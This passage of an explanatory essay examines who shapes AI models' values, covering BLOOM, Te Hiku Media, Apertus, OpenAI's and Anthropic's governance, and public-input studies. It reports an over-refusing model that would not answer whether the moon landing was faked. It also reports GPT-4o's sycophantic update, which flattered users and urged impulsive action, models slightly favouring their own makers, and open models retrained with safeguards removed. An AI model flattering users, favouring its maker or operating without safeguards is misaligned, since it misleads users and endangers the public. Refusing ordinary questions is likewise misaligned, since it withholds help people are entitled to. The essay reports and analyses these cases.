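BLOOM's organisers began with a group of widely spoken languages. Three or more participants who were fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to find suitable text and help prepare it. The final list had 46 languages, including Yoruba, Wolof and Basque, but not German, Japanese or Russian. A company is unlikely to have made that selection, which reflected who had volunteered, much as the features of open-source software reflect who can program. Even with volunteers, the languages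 of sub-Saharan Africa together made up far less than 1% of the text, because so little writing in those languages was available online.

BLOOM's licence let others use and adapt the model but prohibited certain harmful uses. The model's main users were researchers, and newer models soon overtook it. The volunteers had come together to build BLOOM, and once it was finished they had no funded organisation to keep improving it for the public.

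Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster owned by local tribes in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of elders speaking te reo Māori that it wanted to transcribe for learners. No speech-recognition product handled the language well, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud. Within ten days, around 2,500 people had contributed more than 300 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to train a speech recogniser. The New Zealand government later funded an expansion of the work.

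Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian for the people who gave them and allows others to use them only in ways that benefit Māori. It did not release them under an open licence. An open-source licence could not impose that condition, because it may not discriminate between users. A foreign company could take openly licensed recordings, build a product and sell it back to the speakers.

| Project | Who chose the goals | Who paid | Who can change it | Main users |
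|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | University researchers | Swiss public institutions | Anyone with the skill | Public bodies, companies, researchers |
| BLOOM | Volunteer researchers | French research agencies, with unpaid work | Anyone with the skill, within the licence | Researchers |
| Te Hiku's speech recogniser | A tribally owned broadcaster | The broadcaster and New Zealand's government | Te Hiku and people it approves | Te Hiku, speakers and learners |

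The least open of the three projects has the closest tie between the people who set the goals and the people who benefit. Its task was also easier to get right, because speakers can tell at once whether a transcript matches what somebody said. A broadcaster that tried to build a Māori chatbot would face all of Apertus's problems, including deciding whose model to start from and who speaks for the community on questions that divide it.

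### Retraining is cheap, but who does it?

For most groups, changing someone else's model is more realistic than building one, and it can work even against the original builder's wishes. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects that are sensitive in China, and in 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained it to answer questions about them. DeepSeek couldn't prevent this because it had released the model's weights.

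Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, takes the episode as a sign that companies have less control over their models than it seems. Governments could retrain open models to give reliable voting information, and doctors' associations could do the same for vaccines. Peter concedes that the original training still shapes much of a retrained model's output, and that running a service for a large audience costs far more than adapting the model behind it.

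Apertus's records make it possible to estimate what changing a model's values costs. Running the charter stage took two hours on 32 machines with four processors each:

32 × 4 × 2 = 256 processor-hours

The table compares this with other parts of the project, assuming a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The hours for preference training are upper limits, because each of those runs finished in under 12 hours.

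| Stage of Apertus 1.5 | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Charter training, small model | 256 | About $770 |
| Main preference training, small model | Under 1,152 | Under $3,500 |
| Final preference training, large model | Under 6,912 | Under $21,000 |
| Further training on text, images and sound, both models | About 2 million | About $6 million |
| Everything allocated to the project | 9 million | About $27 million |

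The stages that most directly set a model's values are thus among the cheapest, and a town council or a large church could pay for them. Finding people with the skill to carry them out is harder. More than 100 people contributed to Apertus 1.5, yet one wrong software setting led them to drop the charter stage from their larger model. A small group with less experience might not have noticed the damage from the setting, or might have blamed the charter for it.

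Choosing a training method also takes expertise. Liu and colleagues tried to bring models that already leaned towards one political party back to the middle. Training on example answers worked from every starting point when the examples were close to evenly balanced. But training on pairs of better and worse answers left the models near where they had begun when the data was balanced, and moving strongly partisan models to the middle this way took a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some sequences of methods could not restore balance to certain models whatever the data. A community that collected its members' views in fair proportions could therefore pick the wrong method and end up with a model that keeps most of the original builder's leaning.

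Training on examples tended to exaggerate whichever opinion was more common in the data, so a community split 70–30 could easily get a model that gave the majority's opinion much more than 70% of the time. Letting the model reason before answering reduced this effect.

Nobody keeps a full record of who retrains open models, but the organisations known to adapt or test them are public agencies, universities and technology firms. AI Singapore, a national programme, used Apertus as one basis for SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested Apertus 1.5 before its release and found several faults that the team had missed. If Lavrovsky's count of adapted versions is roughly complete, Apertus has about one for every 40,000 downloads.

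*Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that one customer of Tinker, the Thinking Machines retraining service, is Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund that wanted better performance on financial tasks. That is a good reason to retrain a model, but it has little to do with giving a neglected community a model that reflects its values.

SEA-LION is the best example of an open model serving a wider range of people. It supports Southeast Asian languages that American and Chinese companies have less reason to prioritise, and AI Singapore chose to build on Apertus partly because researchers could see exactly what had gone into it. But a government programme in one country still decided what speakers across the region needed. Retraining a model moves such decisions from one builder to another, and users get a say only if the new builder gives them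 one. Perplexity's users had no more say over its retrained version of R1 than over the original.

### What open weights cost in safety

People have also used retraining to remove safeguards. Peter notes that online communities annoyed by refusals soon retrained open models to explain how to make bombs. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, users must agree to an acceptable-use policy and share their contact details before downloading Apertus. These requirements may discourage careless users, but they won't stop someone willing to lie.

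Before each release, the Apertus team made versions of the model with the refusals removed, tested how much these could help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms, and let outside evaluators do the same. A bad enough result would have blocked the release. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the model's limited ability rather than its training to refuse.

That defence weakens as the model improves. Liip and other organisations are waiting for a more capable Apertus before they rely on it, and the project plans to release version 2.0 in 2027. Improvements that make the model useful to more of them will also make a copy stripped of its safeguards more useful to people with bad intentions.

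## Do organisations founded for a public purpose keep serving it?

A mission-driven organisation has staff, an income and founding documents that set out what the money is for, so its work should last longer than that of BLOOM's volunteers. The best-known AI builders of this kind are OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. Both are young, so older organisations are a better guide to whether an organisation keeps to its purpose after it succeeds.

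### Why a ban on paying out profits can earn trust

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann asked why non-profits are common in foreign aid and nursing care but rare in car manufacturing. A non-profit may make a profit, but it can't pay that profit to the people who control it. Hansmann argued that this ban matters most where buyers can't judge what they are getting. Someone who pays a charity to feed a child abroad never sees the meal, so an owner who could keep the leftover money would be tempted to send less food.

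Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the idea into an economic model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). In simplified form, a manager secretly lowers quality if

(share of the saving the manager can enjoy) × (saving) > (discomfort of cheating)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nursing home could save $1,000 per resident by cutting care in a way relatives would never notice, and that cheating bothers its manager as much as losing $500 would. A manager who owns the home keeps the full $1,000 and makes the cut. A non-profit's manager can't take the cash, only benefits such as a nicer office or a lighter workload, worth perhaps 30 cents for each dollar saved. Those benefits come to $300, which is less than the $500, so the manager doesn't cut the care.

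AI models fit this theory fairly well. A user can see whether a program runs, but not whether a summary of a political dispute left out something important.

But the ban removes only one reason to neglect people. Hansmann distinguished non-profits whose customers or donors elect the board, as members of a club do, from those whose directors choose their own successors. If a nursing home's directors choose their own successors, residents can't replace a board that is honest but mistaken about what they need. Similarly, a mission defines an organisation's purpose without determining who may correct the organisation.

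### Drugs that companies had no reason to develop

Non-profit drug development probably has the best record of any mission-driven work on a problem that markets ignored. In *The Lancet* in 2002, Trouiller and colleagues counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 of them, just over 1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which together made up roughly a tenth of the global disease burden.

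Sleeping sickness, one of the neglected diseases, is a parasitic infection that tsetse flies spread in Africa. It is almost always fatal without treatment. In the 1990s the usual drug for its advanced stage, melarsoprol, contained arsenic and killed about one patient in twenty. A safer drug, eflornithine, existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it for sleeping sickness. Eflornithine was later sold in a cream for unwanted facial hair, and supplies for sleeping sickness patients resumed in 2001 after a campaign.

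In 2003, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and public research institutions from countries including Brazil, India and Kenya set up the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi). Its scientists searched old research and found fexinidazole, a compound that the German company Hoechst had dropped in the 1980s. DNDi developed it with the French company Sanofi for about €55 million.

In a trial of 394 patients with advanced sleeping sickness, fexinidazole succeeded in 91% of cases, compared with 98% for the best existing treatment. But the existing treatment required infusions in hospital, while many patients could take fexinidazole at home as a ten-day course of tablets. The European Medicines Agency endorsed it in 2018, and Sanofi donates it through the World Health Organization. Reported cases had already fallen from nearly 40,000 in 1998 to under 1,000, mainly because of screening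 and earlier drugs.

DNDi has stayed close to its purpose even though patients don't run it and donors' priorities affect which diseases it works on. This is partly because it has no shareholders and doesn't depend on sales for income. Regulators and doctors can also check whether its drugs work, so it could not have relied on good intentions alone. Its success didn't change the wider drug market. Of the 336 entirely new drugs approved from 2000 to 2011, four were for neglected diseases, still about 1%.

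### A lender that sold its shares

Compartamos started in 1990 as a Mexican charity that made small loans, mostly to women with tiny businesses. It became a company in 2000 and a bank in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares for about $450 million. Richard Rosenberg, who analysed the sale for CGAP, a microfinance research group based at the World Bank, found that borrowers were paying about 100% a year in interest and tax, and that the bank's annual profits were more than half the value of its equity. At the sale price, the whole bank was worth $1.5 billion, 250 times the roughly $6 million its owners had originally invested.

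Existing owners sold all the shares, so none of the $450 million went to Compartamos to lend. Muhammad Yunus, who had pioneered small loans to the poor in Bangladesh, condemned the sale as a return to moneylending.

The stock market did not simply corrupt Compartamos, which had already charged high interest rates as a non-profit to pay for growth. It grew from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006. Organisations with public purposes, including the original charity, owned about two-thirds of the shares and could spend their gains on other good causes. A later randomised trial of the bank's loans (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) found modest benefits for borrowers and little sign of harm, but no transformation of their lives.

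While Compartamos was a charity, high interest rates could only pay for more lending or for waste. After it stopped being a charity, they also made investors and some of the managers rich. Borrowers had no vote on the rate before or after the change.

### How OpenAI got its present structure

OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to do research without needing to earn a financial return. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, capped at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. The non-profit's board kept control, but the ban on distributing profits that Hansmann describes now applied only to the parent organisation and not to the business.

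In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. The board gave way and Altman returned, while the directors who had worried most about safety lost their seats. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft, which was also a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Neither had any formal right to choose the chief executive.

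In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the people the company affects as well as shareholders' profits. According to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the non-profit would have become a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated a different result in October 2025.

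The business did become a public benefit corporation, and the cap on returns disappeared. But the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them, according to Delaware News (2025). On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a product's release. The Foundation also received about 26% of the company's stock, and Microsoft held about 27%.

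These powers are substantial if the people who hold them are willing to use them. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves. The settlement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who aren't on the company's board. Weissman, a critic quoted in the Inquirer, called the non-profit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is arguably a counterexample, though his reinstatement supports the criticism.

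### What Anthropic's trust and founders control

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up their company as a public benefit corporation, so it never had a non-profit parent or a ban on paying out profits. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group whose members can't gain financially from the company's success. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who designed the trust, says it would first elect one of five directors and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven.

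The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed for its stock market flotation in October 2026. The trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and choose new trustees themselves.

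Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a new share for the company's seven co-founders. It carries no claim on profits but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Ordinary shares, including those sold to the public and those the founders own, carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own large stakes, but mostly in shares without a vote. Employees get a separate class of share that lets them vote on only a few subjects.

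A majority of the seven founders decides how the founders' share votes. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement. So four founders can decide three board seats. If the trustees also vote by majority, three of them can decide the other four seats, although Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of those seats needs an additional approval. Seven people can therefore choose nearly the whole board of a company that sold shares worth more than $100 billion in November 2026.

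It is less clear who could overrule the trust. In June 2026, Gioino reported that a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such mechanism in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, ordinary investors have lost influence over the trust mainly to people inside the company, and the trust's independence now depends partly on the founders it is supposed to help oversee.

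| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board? | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust (four seats) and, in practice, the founders (three) |
| Who picks those electors? | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees pick trustees; the founders picked themselves |
| Who can block a model's release? | Management, the board and the Foundation's safety committee | Management and the board |
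| Which public officials supervise the mission? | Two attorneys general, through charity law and the 2025 agreements | None with a similar role |
| Do users vote? | No | No |

The difference in public supervision comes from OpenAI's history as a charity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Together they must own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. An investor who wants higher profits can sue under this rule if they own enough stock, but customers and others whom Claude treats badly can't sue without it.

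The attorneys general give the public some indirect representation at OpenAI. They could ask a court to enforce the 2025 agreements, but those agreements can change. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to revise any terms that made its shares hard to sell.

### Who writes the rules for the models

The boards influence a model's behaviour only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train Claude.

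A few people wrote Anthropic's specification, which sets the rules for its model. The acknowledgements credit Amanda Askell, a philosopher, as the main author, with large contributions from Joe Carlsmith and others, including the co-founders Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan. Olah and Kaplan also have two of the seven votes that direct the founders' share. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments on the text.

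OpenAI's staff likewise have the final say over its specification, although the company takes suggestions from the public and has surveyed people about some of the rules. The Foundation's safety committee could presumably force a change by blocking a model's release, but most of the specification concerns matters such as tone, honesty and political balance, which would hardly justify doing so.

OpenAI and Anthropic let anyone copy and reuse their specifications. As with open-source software, this doesn't give people the right to change the official version. They can't copy the models, because the weights of GPT and Claude are closed. A user who disagrees with a rule can complain to the company or switch to a competitor. Either company can rewrite its specification at any time without outside consent.

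### Has the mission held back commercial pressure?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both under great pressure to earn money. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A company with commitments this large can't afford to lose many customers, whatever its charter requires.

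OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless each given up or postponed some revenue. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse, and in 2025 it delayed an open-weight model for further safety tests. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Anthropic also chose not to build image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

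These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they don't show that the mission caused it. A company short of computing power might skip video because selling coding tools pays better. Ordinary companies also hold models back. In 2023 Meta, which has no trust or foundation above its board, declined to release Voicebox, a speech generator, because of the risk of misuse. Better evidence would be a choice that clearly cost a mission-driven builder money and that its ordinary competitors refused to make.

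In a dispute with the US Department of Defense in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and risked losing far more than one contract. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department and said that it too ruled out such surveillance. A LexBlog commentary argued that Anthropic visibly resisted and OpenAI did not, even though OpenAI had the more elaborate governance, and attributed the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". One episode can't settle that, and OpenAI may have thought that negotiating was the better way to get the same limits. But if the commentary is right, Anthropic's restraint depended on particular people and could end if they leave.

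Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does, and thinks the company plays down both the dangers and what it would give up to avoid them. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during its restructuring. Fried thinks this matters little, because the Foundation keeps its veto on safety questions and the attorneys general still require it to focus on safety.

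Some of the money does go to people who will never buy a subscription. When OpenAI restructured, its Foundation promised $25 billion for work on diseases and on protection against AI's risks. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a public benefit fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If well spent, these sums could do as much good as DNDi. But they don't give anyone more influence over the models, and a company could be very generous with its profits while its products served a narrow group.

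### The founders' values or the market's?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried and Reiter object that both companies raise money from investors who want profits, then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. They find only one earlier case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

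In 2021 that board decided to end the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. American states sold their investments in Unilever, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had wanted to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where an attempt to put safety first ended with the most safety-minded directors leaving the board.

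Fried therefore preferred Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in June 2026. Trustees who knew that investors could remove them would limit how hard they pushed the company, and would be less likely to provoke a revolt. But such trustees may also give way on the decisions the company created them to make. Two failures are also weak evidence about a third company, and both guardians lost to opponents with unusual advantages, one to a parent company and the other to an irreplaceable workforce.

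The argument about investors leaves out most of the people the models affect. Investors who dislike a mission can sell their shares, and nobody forced them to buy, but users are in a different position. A purely commercial builder has to pay attention to what customers want, at least those who pay well, while a builder with a mission can overrule them for their own good or for other people's. That is useful when a customer wants help with a weapon, but much less so when the founders simply hold different moral views. The founders whom Anthropic calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" also wrote that mission.

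Competition limits this power for the moment. A customer who finds one model preachy can use another, and both companies lose money if many people leave. But customers can only react to faults they can see. In Finke and Casper's test, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were slightly gentler on their own makers, which few customers would notice. Hansmann thought buyers needed a trustworthy seller because of hidden faults like this.

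Hansmann's member-run organisations suggest one possible remedy, which is to let users elect some directors. This would be hard to do well because anyone can open several accounts, most users would not vote, and the people most harmed by a model may not be users. Mozilla's dependence on Google also shows that any board, however it is chosen, has to worry about whoever funds the organisation. Still, a single elected seat on the Foundation's board or on Anthropic's trust would give the public a vote it doesn't have now, and neither company has offered one.

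## Can a commercial builder serve the public by asking it?

Users might not need a seat on the board if companies had to please them anyway. Some people who follow AI expect customers and regulators to shape models' values far more than the builders' own moral views do. A company that ignores its customers usually loses them to a more responsive competitor, and every company has to obey the law. If this view is right, a competitive market and sensible laws matter more than whether a chief executive is a good person.

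Supporters of this view admit that only a few companies can compete because leading models cost so much to train, and that a company with few rivals can disappoint people with little consequence. The view still explains a good deal. For example, Baidu's and Alibaba's models described political figures differently, and Buyl and colleagues suggested that the companies were building for different customers. But the public would benefit only if customers and regulators wanted roughly what the public wants.

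### When users reward flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

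A small change in the weights given to training signals can be enough to push a model towards flattery. In an invented example, a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer does, by 7.2 to 6.8.

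Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' verdict. It later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

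Users' approval was a poor guide here, but asking people can still be useful. A thumbs-up records someone's reaction to one answer, and the same person might say, if asked, that they would rather be told when their plan is bad. OpenAI's specification already discouraged flattery, and that rule served users better than their own clicks did.

### People with little to spend

Markets also give more weight to people who spend more. If a rule pleases one business that pays $1 million a year and irritates 50,000 free users, a company looking only at this year's revenue will keep it. Free users have some influence, because they may pay later or look at advertisements. People who never use a model but live with its effects, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it, have almost none.

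OpenAI says it intends to optimise its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent in the app that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders can't easily check this because the reward signals and their weights are private.

Regulators can protect people who don't pay, but they answer to governments, and some governments want models to protect the state. A company that sells in many countries has to decide how far to go along with each government. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires models to follow local law where OpenAI offers a local version. But if the law forces a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why. This would at least let users know to look elsewhere.

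Companies that want to serve the whole public have a reason to ask people directly, including people who bring in no money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this.

### Rules written by 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies public participation in technology, to let members of the public write a model's rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

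Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution (its specification). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

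The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some models can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question, but the researchers' decision about scope kept the public from settling it.

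To choose among the rest, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A contains 65% of the participants and group B 35%. One statement has the support of 99% of group A and 65% of group B, or 87% overall. Its score is 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.64. A second statement has the support of 86% of each group, so its score is 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was about 0.723, so only the second statement passes, even though it has slightly less support overall.

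This protects minorities better than standard training, which can turn a 60–40 split into 98–2. But it only protects a minority that votes together on many subjects, and it does so by dropping whatever they object to. The resulting constitution contains what nearly everybody already accepts and little about disputes. The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought this would make the training more likely to work.

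### A fairer model that shared fewer opinions

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities. Its rules also described what a model should do, rather than what it should avoid, more often than Anthropic's did.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. People who chatted with both hardly noticed a difference, and the widest gap in their ratings was equivalent to one model winning about 53% of the comparisons.

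The models differed more clearly on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. It also answered more readily when the evidence was clear. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

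On American political surveys, the public's model matched people's opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the model scored worse on representation because it did what the public had asked. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, even on average. Researchers who compare a model's opinions with the public's therefore also need to ask people whether they want it to have opinions at all.

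Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also did not ask participants what to do when two principles conflict, which left the model to resolve such conflicts. For example, a rule to be objective and a rule to be friendly both easily win majority support, but they conflict when someone asks for an opinion on a bad novel they wrote.

The experiment produced a research model, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for the Claude it sells. In March 2024, however, the company said it had added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution because of this research.

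### Ranking answers in 19 countries

OpenAI's study drew participants from a larger part of the world and asked about specific answers instead of principles. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of whom lived in the United States. All of them had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

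Each participant saw five to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people's values differ, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had an AI model write answers that reflected a range of opinions. It then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the company's specification. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

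The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it may make the specification look better than it is. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have agreed with people often whatever rules it was given. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the answers with no specification, or with a rival's, and seeing how far agreement falls.

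A sample of 1,000 is big enough to estimate an overall average. But if two-thirds of the participants came from the 18 countries other than the United States, each of those countries had about 37 participants on average. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random, a result for one country would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The overall average also depends on how many people OpenAI recruited in each country, and Americans made up a third of the sample but are about 4% of the world's population.

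The answers people are asked to choose between matter as much as which people are asked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models. When the answers on offer are too alike, people's choices between them can't show what they disagree about. OpenAI reduced this problem by asking a model for answers from different points of view, but these were still one model's predictions of what people might think.

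### What OpenAI adopted and refused

To turn the rankings into rules, OpenAI looked for cases where participants and the ranking model disagreed most. In one method, an AI model proposed changes to the specification and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's comments and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the comments supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted ChatGPT to respond to hints of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals.

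One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. The specification already allowed general persuasive content, and OpenAI made explicit that this includes content about any political topic, politician, party or campaign, as long as it is for a broad audience. ChatGPT should therefore write a speech in favour of a named candidate. The change mostly clarified the existing principle and removed a possible excuse for refusing.

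OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement, lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt although many participants supported them. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular people, and the other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI objects to tailored political content because it could let somebody manipulate voters individually on a huge scale. The specification gives the example of a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for a candidate and asks ChatGPT to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but no persuasion aimed at him personally. He might well welcome that persuasion, but the model can't distinguish him from a campaign worker posing as him to find out what would work on men like him.

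Participants could not see this problem because each judged single conversations. Something that helps one user can harm everyone when millions do it, which is the gap between direct and social alignment that Korinek and Balwit describe. This is a good reason for OpenAI not to adopt the proposal straight away, and also to explain the danger to participants and ask them again, since they might have agreed with the company.

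### How investors' objections differed from the public's support

OpenAI said that erotica for adults was consistent with its intentions, but that it needed more research and safeguards first. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the feature would launch that December. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company postponed it and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

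Some of the reasons were about safety. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The age-estimation system misjudged about one user in ten, so many children could have got through. Advisers worried about unhealthy emotional attachments. Investors, meanwhile, asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests this objection may have been decisive.

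Shelving the feature was probably sensible, given an error rate of 10%. But the episode shows how little public support influenced the decision. The chief executive and a large share of the survey's participants favoured the feature, yet staff, advisers and investors could still stop it. The participants had no role in the decision after ranking answers, while the investors could keep pressing the company until it gave in.

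### Did either company go back to the public?

OpenAI ran a further study with some of the same people. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) scored new answers using the criteria that participants had written or rated for each request, such as covering both sides of an argument or not scolding the user. 685 of the original participants returned, along with 297 new people from 31 countries. When the criteria scored one answer above another, a participant preferred the same answer a little over 60% of the time. The criteria predicted the group's overall ranking better, getting about three-quarters of the comparisons right.

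This study tested whether the criteria captured what people wanted, not whether they approved of the changes to the specification. OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants in the first study its final proposals, so it may have misread their views. Since 685 people were willing to return, OpenAI could have shown them a few paragraphs.

The criteria also show more clearly whose views an average hides. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary and others wanted the model to point out the drawbacks for women. The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, and they warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views. In one request, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short list, the model should stay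 neutral and also affirm that same-sex relationships are morally equal to heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with both, but a religious parent in Kenya or Texas might not consider the second neutral.

Of the five versions of GPT-5 that Hitzig and colleagues scored, the one that complied most readily with harmful requests matched the criteria worst, so the participants weren't simply asking for fewer restrictions either.

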